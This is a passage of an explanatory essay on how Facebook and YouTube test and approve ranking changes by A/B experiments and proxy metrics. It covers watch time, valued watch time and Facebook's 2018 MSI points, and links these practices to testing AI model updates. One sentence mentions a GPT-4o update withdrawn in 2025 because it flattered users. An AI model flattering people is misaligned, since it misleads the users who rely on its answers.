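# Metric-driven launches at social media and search platforms, and what they show about updating AI models

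## How a ranking change is tested and approved

A ranking system is the software that sets the order in which a person sees items on a platform, such as posts in a Facebook feed, videos recommended on YouTube or results of a Google search. Platform companies change their ranking systems constantly and usually judge each change by experiment. They show the new version to a sample of users, compare what those users do with what other users do on the current version, and release the change to everyone, which is called a launch, if the chosen metrics have improved. Developers of AI models have begun to choose between versions of their models in much the same way, so the platforms' experience may indicate what happens when companies update AI based on user data.

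### The ranking score

Facebook is a convenient example because it has described its feed in public several times. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) lists four elements: the inventory of available stories, the signals that can inform a decision, the predictions the system makes from those signals, and a relevancy score for each story. *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, a Slate article by Will Oremus (2016), reports that the average user's inventory came to more than 1,500 posts a week in early 2016, and that most users would only ever see the top few hundred. The system used hundreds of variables to estimate how likely the user was to like, click on, comment on, share or hide each post, or mark it as spam.

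The system then has to turn several predictions into one number. It multiplies each predicted probability by a ranking weight, which sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The feed ranks posts by this score. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a hide −30. (These numbers are invented, though Facebook adopted its own points scheme in 2018.) The table shows two posts competing for the top place, and how their scores would change if an engineer raised the weight of a comment to 15.

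| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a hide | Score with comment weight 10 | Score with comment weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| A quarrel about local politics | 5% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The quarrel overtakes the photo although neither post has changed. Real ranking algorithms typically have a weighted sum like this at their core, but the full version often has hundreds more terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. An engineer can therefore change much more than the weights, including the models that make the predictions and the data that go into them.

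### One change, from idea to release

Oremus followed a change of this last kind, which Facebook announced in July 2015. Facebook treated hiding a post as a strong sign of dislike. Its data scientists noticed that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, and that a few of these people hid almost every story they saw, including stories they had liked and commented on. They were using the button to mark posts as read, the way people archive email. The engineer Sami Tas wrote code to identify these "superhiders" and give their hides less weight.

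The code first went through an offline simulation. Such a test typically runs the new version on stored data to show engineers how feeds would have looked. It takes few resources and puts no user at risk, but it cannot show how people would respond to posts they never saw. The change then went to a small group of Facebook employees, and later to a small fraction of all users.

This last stage is the A/B test, a randomised experiment that compares users who are shown the change (the treatment group) with users who are shown the current version (the control group). In slides about YouTube, Dorai-Raj and Zigmond, an analyst and an engineering manager at Google, explained why the random assignment matters. They wanted to know whether advertisements made people watch less. In the site's ordinary records, heavier viewing went with more advertisements, but that proves little, because a longer visit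 leaves room for more advertisements. So they withheld different kinds of advertisement from randomly chosen slices of YouTube's traffic, each 0.1% of the total. They found that channels that ran video advertisements on at least 1% of their views lost about 5% of their watches as a result.

At Facebook, the team collected figures at each stage on user activity, time spent, advertising revenue and page loading speed. An automatic alarm notified key team members if a crucial figure moved abnormally. Tas then took the results to the weekly "ranking meeting", where Mosseri and other colleagues questioned him about the effect on the metrics. This was the launch review, where people decide whether to release a tested change. If the team was satisfied that a change was positive and had no unintended consequences, engineers released it gradually to the public. A small proportion of users stayed on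 the old version for weeks or months longer. Such a holdout group lets a company look for slow effects that the test was too short to catch. A company that holds the same users back from many launches can also measure the combined effect of those launches.

Oremus wrote as the company's guest, about a small and uncontroversial fix. He does not say how many changes were rejected at the meeting, but his article establishes that in the mid-2010s a group of named people looked at several metrics before each launch. Mosseri described this to him as "data-informed" and rejected the term "data-driven".

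### What the metrics are for

Most of the figures considered at such a meeting measure engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. The launch metric is the one a change must improve to be released. A guardrail metric need not improve, but it must not worsen beyond a set limit. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) describes a live test at Facebook that divided its metrics this way. The test compared 34 settings of the system that gathers content for ranking, to find the one that raised an objective metric most while keeping a second metric above a fixed floor. The two metrics had a strong tendency to move in opposite directions, so without the floor, a team would have tended to choose settings that improved the first metric by worsening the second.

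Nearly every launch metric is also a proxy metric, a quantity that a company measures because its real goal is too slow, vague or costly to measure. For *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) asked 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms, about this difficulty. The paper describes the typical problem as predicting how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users six months from now, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits. All the participants agreed that tests long enough to observe the real goal are infeasible. Companies instead run short tests and extrapolate from the results to long-term effects.

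People often say that a platform "maximises engagement". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can mean four different things, depending on the level at which the company applies the metric.

| Level | What the metric guides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline goal | The work of a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue, prevalence of content that breaks the rules |
| Holdout comparison | A team's launches over 6–12 months | Difference in daily users or quality from the holdout group |
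| Launch decision | One change, after a test of 1–2 weeks | Difference in clicks, items seen or quality |
| Ranking score | The order of items for one user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

The goals can differ between levels. A team may give comments a heavy weight in the score because tests showed that this brings people back more often, even if nobody at the company is aiming for more comments.

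### The arithmetic of a small gain

Suppose an A/B test ends with average daily use of 30.00 minutes in the control group and 30.06 minutes in the treatment group, a gain of 3.6 seconds per person, or 0.2%. Daily use varies widely from person to person, so suppose also that its standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is 40 minutes. Analysts then have to judge whether the gain could be due to chance in who was assigned to each group.

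The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces. For two groups of *n* users each, it is the standard deviation times √(2/*n*). With 1 million users per group, the standard error is 0.057 minutes, so the observed gain is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the change had no effect, a gap at least this wide would turn up in some 29% of tests. With 5 million users per group, the standard error falls to 0.025 minutes and the same gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which would turn up by chance in roughly 2% of tests. Analysts conventionally call a result statistically significant above 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that a change with no effect passes in one test in twenty. Only the larger test's result is significant by this standard.

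Even in the larger test, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.01 to 0.11 minutes. If the true gain is 0.06 minutes, a test of this size will miss it about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company needs about 7 million users in each group. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many users.

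This is why tests are usually very large. Dorai-Raj and Zigmond report that the smallest YouTube experiments included about 200,000 browsers a day, counted by their cookies. With the figures above, a test with two groups of that size could detect only gains of at least a quarter of a minute. Letham and colleagues found similar difficulty in live tests of such systems, where the measurement error is about as large as the effect itself. Statistical adjustment helps somewhat. Meta's *Improving Experiment Precision with Machine Learning* (2021) describes a method that predicts each person's result with machine learning and uses the prediction as a control variable, which removes part of the variation between people. If the predictions account for half of the variance, the test needs half as many users.

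A gain of 3.6 seconds is worth this trouble because so many people receive it. Across a billion daily users, a number Facebook had passed by 2016, it adds up to a million hours a day. Similarly, a 1% improvement in revenue at Microsoft's search engine Bing was worth $10 million a year in the United States alone. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013) reports this figure and adds that many ideas move key metrics by about 1% and that nobody estimates such effects well in advance. Some features that had excited senior colleagues proved harmful in tests.

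The threshold of one in twenty produces more false positives when a company watches many metrics. Meta tried its adjustment method on 48 outcome metrics that it commonly monitors in experiments. A change with no effect on any of them would still produce two or three "significant" movements on average, so a team that picks its launch metric after seeing the results can nearly always find a success. Fixing the launch rule beforehand guards against this. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) described several such rules for Netflix. One was to launch the version with the highest statistically significant gain in the existing proxy metric, and another applied the same test to a new proxy. They estimated from 123 past tests what each rule would have added to the company's long-term metric, and Netflix adopted the new proxy. A written rule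 is not necessarily binding, though. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues assembled described experimental estimates as one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that the metrics leave out.

### How many experiments companies run

By 2010 Google was testing "almost every change that potentially affects what our users experience", including machine learning algorithms that might affect ranking (Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010, *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*). In 2013 Bing had more than 200 experiments running on any given day, many with millions of users each. If each user could take part in only one test, a company would soon run out of users, so large platforms let tests overlap. The system assigns users to groups separately for each test, so the effects of the other tests fall about equally on both groups.

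The number of experiments has grown since then. Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Top Challenges from the First Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* that thirteen organisations, including Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Twitter, tested a combined total of more than 100,000 treatments in one year. Sigerson and colleagues now estimate that a single platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year. They cite about 100,000 a year at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta.

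These are counts of tests, not launches, and they cover much besides ranking, such as page design, notifications and prices. One improvement may also need several tests. For LinkedIn's business products, *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) reports over 1,000 experiments a quarter for around 300 new features, with experiments typically running for two to four weeks. LinkedIn had previously released changes to these products in quarterly batches without A/B tests.

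### From ranking changes to model updates

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may pose a similar problem to ranking. With a chatbot, the developer tests a change to the language model or to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Some AI products are already tested this way. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes how the team behind Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schoolchildren, evaluates versions of its components offline and then sends a share of live traffic to each. Most of these tests assign versions by conversation, so a pupil may use version A today and version B tomorrow. This yields more data points, but if an effect builds up in a pupil over many conversations, it is hard to tell which version caused it. Developers of general-purpose models have also tested whole updates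 on users. OpenAI did so with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered people.

Platforms and AI developers appear to test changes in similar ways. They try the change on a sample of live users for a short time, measure a proxy for something that matters more, and decide whether to launch. But a ranking change reorders items that other people made, while a model update changes the answers themselves. How much AI developers can learn from the platforms' record depends on what the platforms' metrics captured and missed in practice. YouTube, which changed its launch metric more than once, is an early and well-documented case.

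## YouTube's launch metric: from views to watch time to satisfaction

### Why views favoured misleading videos

In 2011 YouTube introduced a machine-learning system that chose recommendations to maximise video views, and views rose sharply. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over search and recommendations that year, told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld about one of the individual visits his team examined. A user had searched for a boxing match and clicked on a video with a compelling thumbnail, but the video showed somebody talking about the fight. The user gave up within a minute and tried another, and it took four such videos to reach the fight itself.

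Each of those clicks counted as a view. The system that showed this user four other videos first got five views, when leading them straight to the fight would have produced only one. An A/B test with views as the launch metric will therefore tend to favour the worse system. Uploaders also had an incentive to use misleading titles, because a view counted in full however soon the viewer left. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *YouTube's Reply Girls and Other Irrelevant Videos*, Goodrow compared the old system to a salesperson who recommends whichever camera most people buy. He wanted recommendations based on how much customers liked the camera afterwards.

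### The change of 2012

Goodrow's substitute was watch time, the total time people spend viewing videos. He proposed it to YouTube's leaders in September 2011, in an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Stretch*, Wojcicki and Goodrow's chapter in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), explains why many colleagues resisted. Google's search engine was designed to send people to their destination as fast as possible, so keeping them on the site seemed wrong. The change would also reduce views, which creators cared about, and revenue, because advertisements ran only before videos and people would start fewer of them.

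Goodrow argued his case with a hypothetical example. A user asks how to tie a bow tie, and YouTube has a one-minute video that teaches it precisely and a funny ten-minute video that may not teach it at all. Colleagues from Google Search would rank the short video first. Goodrow wanted to rank the long one first because he believed viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. YouTube later had to revise this large assumption.

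He won the argument after six months, and the new recommendation system launched on 15 March 2012. Views fell by almost 20% in a day. Watch time had its second-largest gain up to then, according to Tandon, and most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. A launch review based on views would have rejected the change.

YouTube told creators in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that its system now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. Simply changing a video's length would not help. The company also took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. The increase in watch time could not establish this, because the new system had been built to raise watch time.

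### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, was about to announce a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. He asked a few colleagues how long it would take, and they settled on the end of 2016 because 2015 seemed too soon and 2017 "sounded weird". Wojcicki and Goodrow describe the goal as a tenfold increase, or about 78% growth a year over four years. Mehrotra made it seem less daunting by pointing out that a billion hours was under 20% of the time the world spent watching television.

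YouTube divided the goal using Google's system of objectives and key results, in which each broad objective comes with a few measurable targets. The search team, the main app and the television version each had a target percentage increase. Other targets covered children's viewing, gaming videos and virtual reality. The company set a new objective every year and new targets every quarter. After Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in February 2014, staff at the weekly meeting saw Goodrow's name beside the goal, with a coloured bar showing progress. He had told Mehrotra that he would resign if they missed the deadline.

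Growth was well behind schedule when Wojcicki arrived. She observed that daily watch time is the number of daily viewers multiplied by the average time each one watches. YouTube was doing well on time per viewer, but its research found more room to increase the number of viewers, and she preferred new users to "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much". Both kinds of growth counted equally toward the goal, which YouTube reached in October 2016, according to the Daily Herald's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

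The goal also changed how YouTube decided on launches. Goodrow recalls that YouTube began measuring how everything it did affected watch time. When a change seemed likely to reduce watch time, his team estimated the loss and sought agreement inside the company before going ahead. YouTube could still launch such a change, but its supporters had to make a case for it, which they didn't need to do for a change that increased watch time.

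### Watch time inside the model

A launch metric affects ranking indirectly, by determining which versions YouTube launches. YouTube also built watch time into the ranking score itself. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the method. The model learns from records of videos that YouTube showed to users, some of which they clicked. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, would normally learn the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks for each showing without a click. YouTube's engineers instead weighted each clicked example by the time the user spent watching the video, and gave each unclicked example a weight of 1.

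Suppose YouTube shows a video *N* times to similar users, who click *k* times and watch for *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₖ minutes. The weighted model then learns these odds:

odds = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *N* turns the top into the average watch time per showing, E[*T*], and the bottom into 1 − *P*, where *P* = *k*/*N* is the chance of a click:

odds = E[*T*] / (1 − *P*) ≈ E[*T*] × (1 + *P*) ≈ E[*T*]

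Both approximations hold because people click on only a small share of what they see. If *P* is 2%, the odds overstate the expected watch time by about 2%. In logistic regression, the odds equal e raised to the model's output, so the system can use this value directly as its estimate of watch time.

The table applies this to two invented videos, each shown 1,000 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Odds without weighting | Odds with weighting | True minutes per showing |
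|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 50 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Accurate title | 20 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.100 |

The misleading video ranks first without weighting, but with weighting the accurate one scores almost four times as high. Covington and colleagues explain that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that users do not finish. Their final score was generally a simple function of expected watch time, and they kept adjusting that function based on live A/B tests. Watch time was the company's goal, the main test for launches and the basis of the ranking score, so a flaw in it could affect all three without anyone noticing.

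The product division chose this target metric, and the engineers increased it. When someone asked Covington at a conference in March 2017 how the engineers decided what to aim for, he called it "kind of a product decision".

### A change that cost watch time

Wojcicki and Goodrow say that YouTube made some decisions because they were better for users, even though they reduced watch time. Their example is a policy to stop recommending "trashy, tabloid-style videos", such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the policy had lowered watch time by 0.5%. YouTube kept it, and after three months watch time in the same group was higher than before. Goodrow's later post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), dates YouTube's action against tabloid content to 2015 and gives the eventual gain as 0.5% over two and a half months,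 but doesn't mention the early loss.

People overruled the three-week result and kept a policy that turned out to be good even for watch time. A team that followed the metric mechanically would have dropped it. The case is weaker evidence that YouTube would accept a permanent loss of watch time, because this loss was temporary and Wojcicki and Goodrow name no other case.

### Two videos with equal watch time

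Watch time worked well against the boxing videos, because people leave a misleading video quickly. It works less well for videos that people finish and then regret watching. On the AI Podcast's *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Goodrow described clicking through television channels late at night and ending up watching the film *Under Siege 2*. He said that if asked about it the next day, he would have wished he had gone to bed or read a book.

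Suppose a viewer watches two videos for 20 minutes each, and is glad to have seen one but regrets the other. Both count as one view and 20 minutes, so the 2016 model would learn to score them equally. A change that replaced the regretted video with the other would show no gain in an A/B test, and would look harmful if it reduced watch time by even a few seconds.

YouTube measures satisfaction with surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five counts toward what the company calls "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't respond, so YouTube trained a model on the responses it has to predict how everyone else would rate a video. It checks the predictions against responses kept out of the training data.

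Measuring valued watch time instead of total watch time can reverse a launch decision. For example, users in the control group might watch for 60 minutes a day, including 40 minutes of videos they rate highly, while users in the treatment group watch for 59.7 minutes, including 42 minutes of such videos. The treatment would then lower total watch time by 0.5% but raise valued watch time by 5%.

Surveys solve only part of the problem. The held-back answers measure how well the model predicts the responses of people who answer surveys, who may differ from people who ignore them. Goodrow's regret came the next day, so a survey straight after the film might have missed it. Ratings of single videos can also miss regret about the total time spent watching, since someone can give four stars to each of eight videos and still regret staying up until two in the morning.

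YouTube also took some time to decide how much the new measure should count. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including on comments. The other was "quality watch time", meant to identify videos that do more than keep people watching, and YouTube had not settled how to calculate it. Such metrics influenced search results, recommendations, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics and said it used many measures of success.

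Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher whom Bergen and Shaw interviewed, doubted that viewers' feedback could identify harmful videos. Fans of an extreme channel tend to like its videos. On the five latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to one. Goodrow similarly wrote in his 2021 post that people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend them.

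### Borderline content and the staff warnings

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators, rather than viewers, assess whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or harmful, following published guidelines. A model trained on their assessments then scores videos across the site, and YouTube demotes those the model classifies as borderline, regardless of how long people would have watched them.

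By June 2019, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported in December that the company had made over 30 changes and that watch time had fallen by 70% on average. The second figure covers only the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. It compares four weeks in September and October with January, without a holdout group. A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but YouTube both defined the category and measured the fall.

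YouTube continued to recommend videos that some viewers regretted watching. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* (2021), volunteers flagged 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of their reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. The volunteers had signed up to report bad videos, so the figures do not measure how common regret is among ordinary viewers.

YouTube could have acted earlier. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, had proposed nearly the same policy before he left in 2016. Videos that came close to breaking the rules would stay on the site but would not be recommended. The proposal reached the head of YouTube policy, but YouTube turned it down. The investigation in the Daily Herald drew on accounts from more than twenty current and recent employees, several of whom described similar warnings. One had wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos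 that fell just short of breaking its hate-speech rules. In February 2018, after a video on the trending page claimed that survivors of a school shooting were actors, policy staff suggested limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources, but managers refused.

YouTube's spokeswoman disputed that the company put engagement above everything else. She said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems, had used satisfaction surveys in recommendations since 2017, and had made more than 30 policy updates in 2018. She also said extreme content generally does not perform well on the site. These replies mostly concern the period after the billion-hour drive and do not refute Zunger's account. However, most of the critics were anonymous, and the person who described the 2018 refusal did not know the reason for it, only that YouTube was trying to increase viewing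 of news at the time. The investigation establishes that staff raised the problem years before YouTube acted, but it provides weaker evidence that watch time was the reason for the delay.

### The goal in court

The billion-hour goal came up again in February 2026, when Goodrow, by then a vice president, testified in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old Californian had sued YouTube and Meta, claiming that their products had harmed her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed Goodrow documents in which the company treated engagement as a priority and pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. Lanier also said that features such as autoplay put users on a "treadmill of continuous checking". A jury later found both companies liable, but *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that they have contested the verdict.

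The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that Goodrow replied, "YouTube is not designed to maximise time." He said it was designed to give people the most value, and that the company did not want anybody to be addicted. Dinzeo's *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (2026) also reports that he defended the goal as a measure of value to users.

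He had made this argument before the trial. *You know what's cool?* (2017), his post celebrating the billion hours, called time a better guide than views to whether a viewer really enjoyed a video. But even a company that sincerely uses time as its measure of value will ship whatever increases time, unless it has some other way to tell which hours viewers valued and which they regretted. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the recommendation system began to "focus on satisfaction" in 2016, the last year of the drive. For most of the four years before that, YouTube largely assumed that an extra hour of viewing was worth having.

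## Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions

While YouTube had counted every extra hour of viewing as a gain, Facebook announced in January 2018 that it expected people to spend less time on its site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Facebook turned this goal into a points-based metric called MSI, which it used to rank posts and to judge changes to the ranking.

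Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. They are good evidence of what Facebook's employees measured and believed at the time, but the public knows many of them only through the passages that journalists chose to quote.

### The public reason and the internal one

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change as good for users' well-being. A month earlier, two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, had reviewed the evidence on social media and mental health. Fortune (2017) described one experiment from their review, in which students who passively read Facebook for ten minutes reported worse moods than students who posted or talked with friends. Burke's own research had linked messages and comments between close friends to better well-being. But the review also covered a study in which people who clicked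 more likes and links reported worse mental health, so the evidence supported conversation between close friends but not every kind of interaction.

Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's feed would favour posts that inspire back-and-forth discussion, such as a friend's request for advice or a news article that people want to talk about. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from Pages, the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures. Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. Mosseri added that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

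Facebook's internal reason for the change was that people had begun to interact less. Using company memos and training videos, Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021) that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. Original posts, such as those people write about their own lives, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop the decline. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

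The two reasons are compatible. In one training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the internal reason makes the change look less like a sacrifice. In late 2017, the time users spent on Facebook had already fallen by about 5%, or some 50 million hours a day, after the company changed its video recommendations. WGBH (2018) reports that Zuckerberg welcomed this, and said that time spent interacting is more profitable than time spent passively watching video or reading news. Facebook therefore expected to lose the time that was least profitable.

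### How Facebook chose the points

Facebook employees had "a little over one month" to decide how much weight to give a like relative to a comment, according to an internal note of 21 December 2017 quoted in Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts each kind of feedback would prompt people to write.

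The weight of a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting, which the company was worried about internally. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A survey about the feedback people like to receive cannot show whether their friends were glad to see their posts.

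These were the points for the first half of 2018. The two reports disagree about replies to event invitations.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |
| RSVP to an event | 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz, 15 according to Metz |

A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The survey supported this step, because respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. It gave less support to the points for reshares, because many respondents placed little value on having their posts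 reshared.

Suppose a friend's holiday photograph gets 100 likes and 4 significant comments, while an argument about politics gets 20 likes and 30 significant comments. If all the interactions are between friends and count in full, the totals are:

photograph: (100 × 1) + (4 × 30) = 220

argument: (20 × 1) + (30 × 30) = 920

The argument gets more than four times as many points as the photograph from fewer than half as many interactions. Even if all the participants were strangers to one another, the 0.3 multiplier would leave the argument with 276 points, still more than the photograph.

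Arguments also tend to produce more of the comments that earn 30 points. Someone who enjoys a photograph can tap the like button or write "Beautiful picture!", which is too short to count as significant. Someone who disagrees with a post usually explains why, which invites a reply. Two people who contradict each other fifteen times each can produce all 30 comments. An insult earns as many points as a message of condolence if both are long enough. Facebook later tried to correct some of this. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists an internal plan to stop counting engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments toward the metric.

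Facebook ordered the feed by the points it predicted each post would earn. As with watch time at YouTube, the same flaw could therefore affect both the ranking and the metric Facebook used to evaluate it.

### What the tests and surveys found

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests before the launch, each applying MSI at a different strength to a subset of users. She said MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already took likes, comments and shares into account.

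Hagey and Horwitz report that in further tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The tests suggest that MSI did part of what Facebook wanted, but not that it reversed the decline in comments, because MSI could produce more comments than the old ranking even while comments were falling in both test groups.

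A November 2019 research note, which Metz quotes, was more favourable, describing MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. This seems to conflict with the fall in time spent, although people may have spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook. Neither report gives the size of these effects, so it is hard to judge how the gains compared with the losses.

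The same note recorded some failures. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video. In early 2019, about a year after the change, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, or visits, one of Facebook's own growth measures.

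Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Hagey and Horwitz do not give the proportion or compare the answers with those of a holdout group, so some of the dissatisfaction may have had other causes. However, according to one memo, users found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and it was also more trustworthy. The emphasis on closeness seems to have worked better than the emphasis on comments and reshares.

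An outside study, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), compared the 2018 update with ranking changes in 2016 and 2021 and found that it had the most dramatic effect on what people's feeds contained. Its effect on the political share of the feed was immediate and lasting. Facebook was showing fewer posts from Pages, but political content probably remained because controversy generates the interactions that MSI rewarded.

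### How publishers and parties adapted

Many publishers lost readers. According to the data firm Comscore, traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. These figures don't isolate the effect of Facebook's change, but Mosseri had warned Pages to expect less traffic.

In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about the posts that still did well. The list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. If Facebook had classed every comment as significant and between friends, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its news videos and its articles on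 animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a commercial interest in changing the ranking, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. In November 2018, a researcher at the company found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed to other popular publishers. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could attract both.

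Political parties described a similar pressure. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

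The Polish figure is an estimate by the party's own staff, which Facebook's researchers wrote down and journalists later quoted. Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Metz name the party or cite a count of its posts. The party may also prefer to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning. But the staff were describing their own decisions, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts. The estimate is good evidence that campaigners believed negative posts worked and acted on that belief, but poor evidence of how much they changed. Facebook's tests before the launch could hardly have revealed this change in campaigning, because no party would rewrite its posts for a small sample of users.

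Public data offer only limited support. The firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017 with the clashes over Catalan separatism, before Facebook introduced MSI. In the United States, *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that local Republican parties received twice as many shares as local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) adds that Republican pages saw no similar rise on Twitter, so a general change in political mood is a less likely explanation. But Reuning cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

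Other research complicates the idea that MSI simply rewarded negativity. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) examined news posts on Facebook in six countries, including Poland. Negative posts got fewer reactions and comments than other posts, and negativity had no effect on shares, though the results varied widely between outlets. But a post can start a quarrel without being negative, as BuzzFeed's list did, and users may respond differently to news stories than to political parties' attacks. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), a study of the links people shared, concluded that determining the precise role of the weights would require more detailed information.

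### Downstream MSI and the April 2020 decision

The points described so far concern what people do with a post that they see. Facebook also gave a post credit for what might happen after someone passed it on. This part of the ranking was called downstream MSI. It made a post more likely to appear in a person's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In simplified form:

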